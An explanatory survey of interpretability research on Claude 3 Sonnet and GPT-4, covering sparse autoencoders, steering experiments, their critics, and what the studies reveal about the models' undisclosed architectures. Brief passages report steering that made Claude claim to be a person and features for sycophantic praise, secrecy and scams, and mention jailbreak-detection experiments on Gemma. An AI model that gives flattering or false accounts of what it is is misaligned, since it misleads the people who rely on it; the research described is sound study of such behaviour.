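# What Interpretability Studies of Claude and GPT Models Reveal About Their Undisclosed Architectures

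## The parts of a language model and the tools for reading them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them to compute its output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, have both published interpretability studies of models they sell. Neither company discloses how large those models are or exactly how it built them.

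In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" that predicts the next piece of text, but withheld its size, hardware, training compute and training method. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million patterns of activity inside the model, many of them matching ideas that a person can name. Two weeks earlier, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they extracted up to 34 million such patterns from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* identifies which pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but omits the model's size, including its number of layers, and the units on some plots, for safety and competitive reasons.

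*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's later shift away from decomposing whole models into parts and towards safety work that is useful now or will be within 6 to 18 months. Readers still need the vocabulary of the earlier programme to understand either company's studies.

### Inside a transformer

Claude and GPT are transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

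Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can include information from a noun twenty words back. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number (the simplest sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

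Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. For each token, it is a vector with $d$ entries, where $d$ is the model's width. The width is the same at every layer because vectors of different lengths can't be added. A researcher who studies the residual stream at one point works with vectors of the model's full width, but can write up the work without mentioning how many layers come before or after that point. Papers on models with undisclosed architectures often give only a relative depth, such as "halfway through".

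Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are entries of matrices. A model's size usually means its parameter count. In the textbook design with width $d$, attention uses four $d \times d$ matrices and an MLP with $4d$ neurons adds another $8d^2$ parameters, so one layer holds about $12d^2$. Calculating the whole model's parameter count therefore requires both the width and the number of layers.

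This arithmetic does not hold for many recent models. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any one token, so its size can be given as either number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the chosen experts as supplying 4,096 neurons, with one shared expert active for every token. Barez and colleagues list other variants, including several redesigns of attention, and OpenAI's phrase "Transformer-style model" is broad enough to cover all of them.

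### Concepts as directions

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that computes the same thing. MLP neurons are more likely to have individual meanings, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

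Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A feature is a direction that appears to stand for one concept. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect models to store concepts this way. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can detect in one step a concept stored along a direction, while recovering a concept stored in a more complex form would take several layers.

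The evidence that models represent features linearly is good but uneven. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version: some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. The weak version survives partly because it is hard to refute. Results also depend on which concept researchers look for. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is linear applies to a given model, layer, concept and dataset, and may not hold for others. A direction found in an open model such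 as Llama is therefore weak evidence about Claude.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, interference stays low because few are active at once, and a nonlinear function can remove the slight false activations.

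Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposing pairs. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. The theoretical work *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) extends this to language models and finds that a single layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and the next layer can still read them, as long as few enough are active at once. A count of a model's features therefore reveals very little about its width.

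Whether large models work this way is unsettled, and much of the evidence from 2026 counts against the hypothesis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain MLP neurons describe the model as sparsely as the learned features meant to replace them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. On the other side, inneratom-ai measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in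 the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

If the critics are right, individual neurons are easier to interpret than the field assumed. The feature studies of Claude and GPT would still hold, because a direction that changes a model's output does so whether or not the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool that both companies used in 2024 to find such directions. It is a small network separate from the model. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model, save the activation vectors $x$ at one chosen place, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a big dictionary of directions:

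$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The first formula, the encoder, turns the $d$ numbers of $x$ into $F$ feature activations, where $F$ is usually much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these activations to zero. The second formula is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its activation. Training lowers the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping the number of active features low. To keep that number low, Anthropic used an L1 penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI used a fixed cap, the TopK rule, for GPT-4. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a label for it, or have another language model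 do so.

A toy model with a width of 3 and six features is small enough to check by hand. Let the features sit in opposing pairs on the three axes:

| Axis | Positive direction | Negative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | computer code |
| 2 | dogs | tax law |
| 3 | sarcasm | bridges |

Suppose a token in a French sentence about a bridge produces the activation vector (2, 0, −1). The encoder has one row per feature, such as (1, 0, 0) for French and (−1, 0, 0) for code. Its biases are zero, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder outputs 2 for French, 1 for bridges and 0 for the other four features. The decoder then computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, −1) = (2, 0, −1). The reconstruction error is zero, and two of the six features are active.

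The scheme fails when both features in a pair are active at once. A French comment inside computer code puts +1 and −1 on the first axis, which sum to 0, so the encoder detects neither feature. This matters less when features are sparser. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze one such pair in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where each feature is independently on with probability $p$ and otherwise off. The nonlinear readout then recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. That is about 95% if each feature is on for one token in twenty, but only 57% if each is on for three in ten. Without the nonlinear step, no readout recovers more than half the variance, however rare the features are.

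The six features could instead lie along the lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty faces. Each feature would then overlap with each of the other five by about 0.45 (the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring sign), rather than overlapping completely with one. Shi and colleagues give the Welch bound, a theorem under which at least one pair among any six directions in three dimensions must overlap by at least that much. Both layouts have the same total squared overlap, which is the lowest possible, so a network can redistribute interference but not eliminate it.

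The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because its directions are known in advance. A real SAE has to learn them from data, and nobody knows the correct directions for Claude or GPT-4. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE can also split one concept over several features. Researchers also choose the number of features, $F$. They could train an SAE with twelve features on the same three-dimensional toy without changing the underlying model. The 16 million and 34 million figures are therefore primarily the sizes of the SAEs.

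### Observing a feature and steering with it

Researchers use features in two ways. The first is observation, in which they run text through the model and record where a feature is active. If a feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and hardly anything else, the activations at that point contain information about the bridge. Observation alone does not show whether the model uses that information.

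Researchers test whether a direction can influence a model's behaviour by intervening on it. In steering, they strengthen or suppress the direction while the model runs and see how the output changes.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that looked alike but responded differently to steering. They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs. When the prompt asked for the color of grass, both features were active on the same token and appeared to be about green, with similar top examples and similar effects on the output vocabulary. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical color codes used in web pages. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed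 the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. A steering experiment that finds no effect is therefore evidence only about the prompts tested.

The same team tested how well observation predicts the outcome of steering. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group having an effect, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457 using the passages that activated each feature. It scored 0.355 when also given the feature's effects on the output vocabulary and its connections to later features. The test was small, but it suggests that labels based on example passages alone, as most SAE labels are, are a poor guide to the effects of steering.

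Intervention also has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of that representation. Shi and colleagues place causal influence fifth on a scale of six claims about a feature. The sixth claim is that an account of the feature correctly predicts what the network will do in cases the account was not fitted to.

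### Four kinds of disclosure

What the companies' papers disclose about a secret model, and what they leave out, falls into four classes.

1. Details stated outright. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet is smaller than its MLP layer. Accepting these takes only trust in the company.
2. Details that a reader can calculate. An SAE of the form above has $2dF + F + d$ parameters. A laboratory that published the toy SAE's total, 45, along with its six features would have given away the width: (45 − 6) / 13 = 3. Such a result is only as good as the formula behind it. For an SAE without the decoder bias the same numbers would give 3.25, which cannot be a width.
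3. Facts about what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active on the Golden Gate Bridge in text and also in images. Claims like this rest on observation, on steering or on both, and they inherit the weaknesses of each.
4. Details withheld, whether the company refuses openly, as OpenAI did over GPT-4's size, or simply passes over the matter.

Most findings in the interpretability papers concern what the models have learned, and they reveal little about architecture. A feature for a bridge, for example, could occur in a model of almost any width and depth. Numbers that describe the SAE are also easy to mistake for facts about the model. OpenAI reported an autoencoder with 16 million latents, but this number is evidence about GPT-4's architecture only if another published number relates the autoencoder's size to the model's width.

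## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and was still selling when the study came out that May. They used the fine-tuned assistant available to customers rather than the base model, which had only been pretrained to predict text. Eight months earlier, the same team had shown that SAEs could find interpretable features in a single-layer transformer, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Anthropic posted the study again as a preprint in May 2026. In the abstract, the researchers acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

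### The three autoencoders

The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They called this the "middle layer" but did not give its number. Working with the residual stream also took less compute than working with the MLP. Because the residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, a feature that several of those layers build jointly should appear in it whole.

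Training minimized the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\,\|w_i\|\,\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The second term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation, so the SAE does best by leaving most features at zero. The factor $\|w_i\|$ closes a loophole. Without it, the SAE could halve every activation, double the length of every direction, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty. The team set $\lambda$ to 5, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equalled the model's width.

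The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active, with true strength $s$ and a direction of length 1. If the SAE estimates its strength as $z$, the loss is $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 5$, the SAE underestimates the feature by 2.5 and misses it if $s$ is below 2.5. On real text, many overlapping features are active at once, so the error varies, but Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

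They trained three, and counted a feature as dead if it was never active over a sample of 10 million tokens:

| SAE | Features | Dead | Live (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Excluding dead features reduces the count of 34 million by two thirds.

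Readers can't work out the model's width from these numbers. The team was free to choose the three sizes, and it chose powers of two ($2^{20}$, $2^{22}$ and $2^{25}$), which are round numbers in computing. Many papers on open models give the SAE's size as a multiple of the width. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the 73,728 features they used for Gemma-2-2B were 32 times the width, which makes the width 73,728 / 32 = 2,304. Anthropic published no such ratio for Claude.

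### Incidental facts about the model

A few remarks in the study describe the model itself. Templeton and colleagues confirm that Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer when they mention that the transformer architecture prevents it from forgetting a word on request, although it responds as if it had. They also say that the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer. This adds very little, because it is true of nearly every transformer (the textbook MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream), and it doesn't settle whether Claude's MLPs consist of separate experts.

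Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, and many of the SAE features respond to matching images even though the team trained the SAEs on text alone. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on pictures of the bridge, and a feature for software backdoors is active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. So by the middle of the network, the model represents at least some concepts along the same directions whether they appear in text or images. The match between text and images is hard to dismiss as an artifact of SAE training, since that training included no images.

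The model might share these directions because the first half of the network brings text and images together, or because a separate image-processing component already delivers vectors that resemble those for text. The sharing is incomplete. Some features are active on almost any image, and to find the ones specific to the bridge, the team had to discard those also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The team picked its test images by hand, so the study gives no estimate of how many features respond to both text and images.

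Templeton and colleagues disclose that they trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. They don't describe the mixture, and the example passages they print come from public datasets. They add that the SAE data contained no conversations in the format Anthropic uses for fine-tuning. This limits what the study can show about fine-tuning, because an SAE learns the directions that its training text activates and could easily miss one that matters only in conversations with users.

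### Code errors, addition and a basketball player

Most of the study concerns what the model has learned. The evidence for each feature comes first from observation and then from steering. To steer, the team split the residual stream at the middle layer into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. At every token, they set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's natural range, up to about ten times its observed maximum in either direction. At a hundred times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

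One feature in the 1M SAE was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It was also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a much less common programming language, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence about street directions. It also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and writing through a null pointer. These responses show that the feature is not just a detector for typing errors or particular words.

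When the code error feature was set to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to faulty code with the output the code would have had without the bug. When the prompt ended with an extra marker for a new line of code, the model instead rewrote the function with the bug fixed. Templeton and colleagues warn that this last result depends on the details of the prompt, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error.

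The addition feature is even harder to explain by surface text. It is active on a function's name if that function adds numbers. The feature was active on "bar" when the team defined "bar" to add, but not when they defined it to multiply. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. The team then gave the model a function that multiplies, asked for the result on 1 and 2, and held the addition feature at five times its maximum activation. The model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs. So the model represents what a function does, at least in simple cases, and later layers use that information to compute the answer.

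A third example concerns reasoning in several steps. The prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model needs to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, to California, and to its capital. With thousands of candidate features, the team needed a quick way to find the ones that mattered. They estimated the effect of each feature on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer, by

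$$a_i = z_i\; w_i \cdot \nabla_x\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The gradient measures how a small change in the residual stream would shift the preference, and the formula applies it to the part of the residual stream that feature $i$ accounts for. They then checked the estimates by setting each active feature to zero and running the model again.

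The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Selecting only the most active features would have missed some of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Across this prompt and one other, a feature's measured effect had a correlation of just 0.12 with its activation, compared with about 0.81 with the formula's estimate. When the question was changed to ask about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

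This is good evidence that the model has the intermediate facts available halfway through the network and that its answer depends on them. It doesn't establish the order of the steps, because all five features come from the same layer. The Lakers feature may have helped to produce the California feature, or both may have come straight from Bryant's name. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method mostly found features of the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate work happened in earlier or later layers.

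In ordinary text, the assistant feature is active on dialogue and on the idea of an assistant. It is also active on a wide variety of prompts in Claude's chat format. When asked who it is, Claude normally answers that it is an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature set to minus two times its maximum activation, it answered "I am a person who is here to help you." The team speculates that the feature plays an important part in the model's persona. If so, fine-tuning built the persona partly out of a concept that already existed in the pretraining text. That is plausible, but the SAE was trained without chat data, so it was likely to find a concept of that kind and would have had trouble finding one that fine-tuning created from scratch.

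Other features represented sycophantic praise, secrecy, scam emails and similar safety concerns, and steering the model with them produced the matching behavior. The team cautioned against reading much into the existence of these features. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal even if it is not disposed to betray anyone.

### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the 34M SAE. They ran each borough's name through the model, had Sonnet explain each of the five most active features, and asked a human rater whether any explanation singled out the borough.

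The missing boroughs fit a general pattern in which rarer concepts are less likely to have features. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether having a feature depended on how often the concept occurs in text. Common concepts nearly always had one. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly once in every 12 million tokens for the 34M SAE. An SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65% of features still died, it would need nearly three billion in total.

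A larger SAE also divides concepts that a smaller one had already found into more features, an effect called feature splitting. The single San Francisco feature in the 1M SAE corresponds to two features in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. Some features in the larger SAEs are new, such as a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features that has no counterpart in the 1M SAE. Because of splitting, neither the total number of features nor the number of live ones measures how many concepts the model has.

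A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. The model may represent the concept with a combination of features, as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The team thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the middle layer contains, and that extracting every feature at every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because of the model's training or the SAE's, since the two used such similar text.

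### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The evidence that the features are interpretable in general, and not just in a few well-studied cases, comes from automated scoring. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. The features scored significantly better than the neurons. Later work on neurons has weakened that comparison, and the scoring method has also been criticized.

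Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on models from Pythia, a family of open transformers, with SAEs trained on several copies of each model with randomized parameters. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote explanations for a sample of 100 features per SAE, then used them to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model tested, scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

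The control suggests that interpretable features can come from the text itself. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, and most words are rare, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "bridge" in a network whose weights encode nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues consider whether random networks preserve the sparse structure of text or amplify it, but do not decide between the two explanations.

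In random networks, a feature tended to be active on one token or a few. In trained networks, features were active on a growing variety of tokens towards the later layers, as one would expect if they stood for increasingly abstract concepts. Average interpretability scores did not show this difference in kind.

For Claude, this weakens the averages much more than the individual cases. We wouldn't expect a random network to use one direction for a misspelled Python variable, a division by zero and a null pointer in C, but a different one for a misspelled word in a sentence. Nor would we expect it to use the same direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek text and in photographs. But the team tested only a handful of features this way, and chose them because they looked interesting. It is unknown how many of the other live features reflect something the model learned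 rather than the text that passed through it. Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer model did include a random network, and its scores were distinguishable from the trained model's. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest model but found that it narrowed as models grew, which is a concern for a model as large as Claude.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but blamed part of it on the scoring method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs would learn features of the data rather than of the model.

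### Random directions in a trained network

Steering avoids the problem of random networks, since a network that has learned nothing has no sensible behavior to change. It is more exposed to a second test, in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but randomized parts of the SAE. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they froze the feature directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

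The soft-frozen SAEs' features were almost as interpretable as those of normal SAEs, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Another test measured causal editing, where an intervention should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak. The soft-frozen SAEs scored as high as 0.78 on this test, while normal SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

These results are less damning than they first look, because a soft-frozen direction can still learn a great deal. A cosine of 0.8 lets it turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen directions scored lower on the editing test, at 0.57 to 0.62, and in another SAE design they explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for normal training. Still, 0.57 is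 a high score for random directions, and frozen and normal SAEs tied at 0.70 on a test of how well a single feature identifies a topic or a sentiment.

A successful steering experiment on Claude shows that the later layers respond to a direction in a particular way. It doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's own units, because among enough directions, some will be close enough to a useful one to steer the model. The addition feature can be good evidence that Claude tracks what functions do even if the model represents addition along a somewhat different direction, or along several.

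Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features far more frequent than others. Four modern SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all from the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. Claude's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so that figure alone is weak evidence that their directions are right.

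Anthropic's L1 design was not among the four. Heap and colleagues tested an L1 design on simpler artificial data, and it recovered the true features almost perfectly, but only when the penalty $\lambda$ was within a certain range. Claude's true features are unknown, so they can't be used to find that range. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 because that value tended to give interpretable features, but wrote that they had little confidence it was the best choice.

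### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, SAE features should help with a task people care about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labeled examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts given to the open model Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 others, which used different datasets and different jailbreaks.

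The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted for a small set of meaningful concepts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, but that improvement suggests that SAEs trained on ordinary text, like those for Claude, miss something about conversations. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, because the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that the model contained.

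Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though they had found SAEs helpful for spotting accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), working in parallel, matched that benefit too with simple methods that did not use SAEs.

A small experiment in the Claude study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which steering with a feature worked, and built an alternative direction for each from one or two examples. Steering with the alternative worked for two concepts and failed for the other five. The results probably differ because of the number of examples. A feature needs no labels, which is an advantage when labels are scarce, but the advantage disappears when there are thousands. Anthropic's team anticipated this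 and limited their claim to cases with few examples.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that DeepMind's test did not measure what it was supposed to. Even a perfect SAE, with every concept clean and nothing missing, might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier limited to a few human-readable concepts won't necessarily generalize better. On this view, the result is evidence against using interpretability for that task, but weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from "harmful intent" as the datasets define it. An SAE that found the model's concept would then lose to a probe trained on the dataset's definition, even though the SAE described the model more accurately.

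A DeepMind author replied that the change of priorities was based on several failed applications and known defects of SAEs, and that the size of the gap was itself a bad sign.

The SAEs lose information in reconstruction, which is a weakness whichever side is right. The two sides also came closer to agreeing. A DeepMind author described SAEs as a way to group activations without labels, like clustering, rather than a method for finding a model's "true representational directions". Marks agreed and added that vague and approximate interpretability may still be useful.

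### The debate in 2026

The critics have since narrowed their claims. Heap and colleagues originally claimed in the title of their random-network paper that SAEs can interpret randomly initialized transformers. The version accepted at ICLR 2026 has the present title, which attributes the problem to the metrics, and they state that SAEs may well capture information that trained models have and random ones lack. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

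The methods for evaluating SAEs have serious problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. The others were noisier than expected and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones. Such tests may also fail to distinguish a trained SAE from a frozen one, so the problem affects evidence against SAEs as well as evidence for them. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) report little agreement on which benchmarks to use and point out that the usual scores mix the quality of a feature with the quality of the sentence that explains it.

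Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs steer models. The AxBench benchmark found that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* had challenged this finding by June 2026.

Comparisons with random networks and frozen directions could show how far these objections weaken the Claude study's findings. Anyone can run these comparisons on Pythia or Gemma, but only Anthropic can run them on Claude 3 Sonnet, because they require access to the model's parameters or activations.

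## Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

OpenAI's study of GPT-4 contains far more measurements than Anthropic's study of Claude, but far fewer examples of individual concepts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted to develop a method for training very large SAEs on any language model, and a way to predict how the reconstruction error falls as an SAE grows. They trained their largest SAE, with 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They also trained SAEs on smaller relatives of GPT-4 and on GPT-2 small, an openly available model from 2019, so it is easy to attribute findings to GPT-4 that come only from GPT-2.

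### GPT-4 and its smaller relatives

The paper adds a few details to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*'s phrase "Transformer-style model". GPT-4 belongs to a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that share its architecture and training setup. A plot in the later conference version, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), colors these models by pretraining compute, on a scale from one millionth of GPT-4's compute to the full amount. Because the plot gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, it shows the range of compute across the series but not the size of any model.

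The SAEs read the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized in predicting the next token. The fraction alone doesn't give the number of layers, and its exact meaning depends on how the team numbers them. They place layer 8 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through, which is right only if the numbering starts at zero.

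An appendix also mentions layernorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before another part of the model reads it. For a residual stream vector $h$, layernorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g \odot u + b, \qquad u = \frac{h - \bar h}{s},$$

where $\bar h$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $h$, the vectors $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Attention then multiplies the result by a matrix $W$. Since $W(g \odot u)$ equals $(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,u$, one can multiply $g$ into $W$ in advance and get the same output. Gao and colleagues folded the layernorm weights into the attention weights in this way and trained their SAEs on the simpler vector $u$, scaled to length 1. So GPT-4 applies layernorm between the residual stream and attention, as GPT-2 does. Most transformers of the period did the same, and the detail leaves open whether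 GPT-4's MLPs consist of separate experts.

Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the activations came from the base model or a version fine-tuned for customers. They compare the model's loss with pretraining compute, which suggests they used the base model. If so, they trained their SAE on activations from GPT-4 before fine-tuning, whereas Templeton and colleagues studied the assistant that Anthropic sold.

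Scaling every vector to the same length also makes the reported errors more trustworthy. In many models a few tokens, often the first in a text, have very large activations along one direction. An SAE can easily reconstruct that direction and score well while missing much of the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that SAEs trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The paper also tests the SAEs that OpenAI published for GPT-2. The share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall share on raw activations, but only 1.03 times on normalized ones. OpenAI normalized GPT-4's activations too, so its error figures for GPT-4 are probably free of this distortion.

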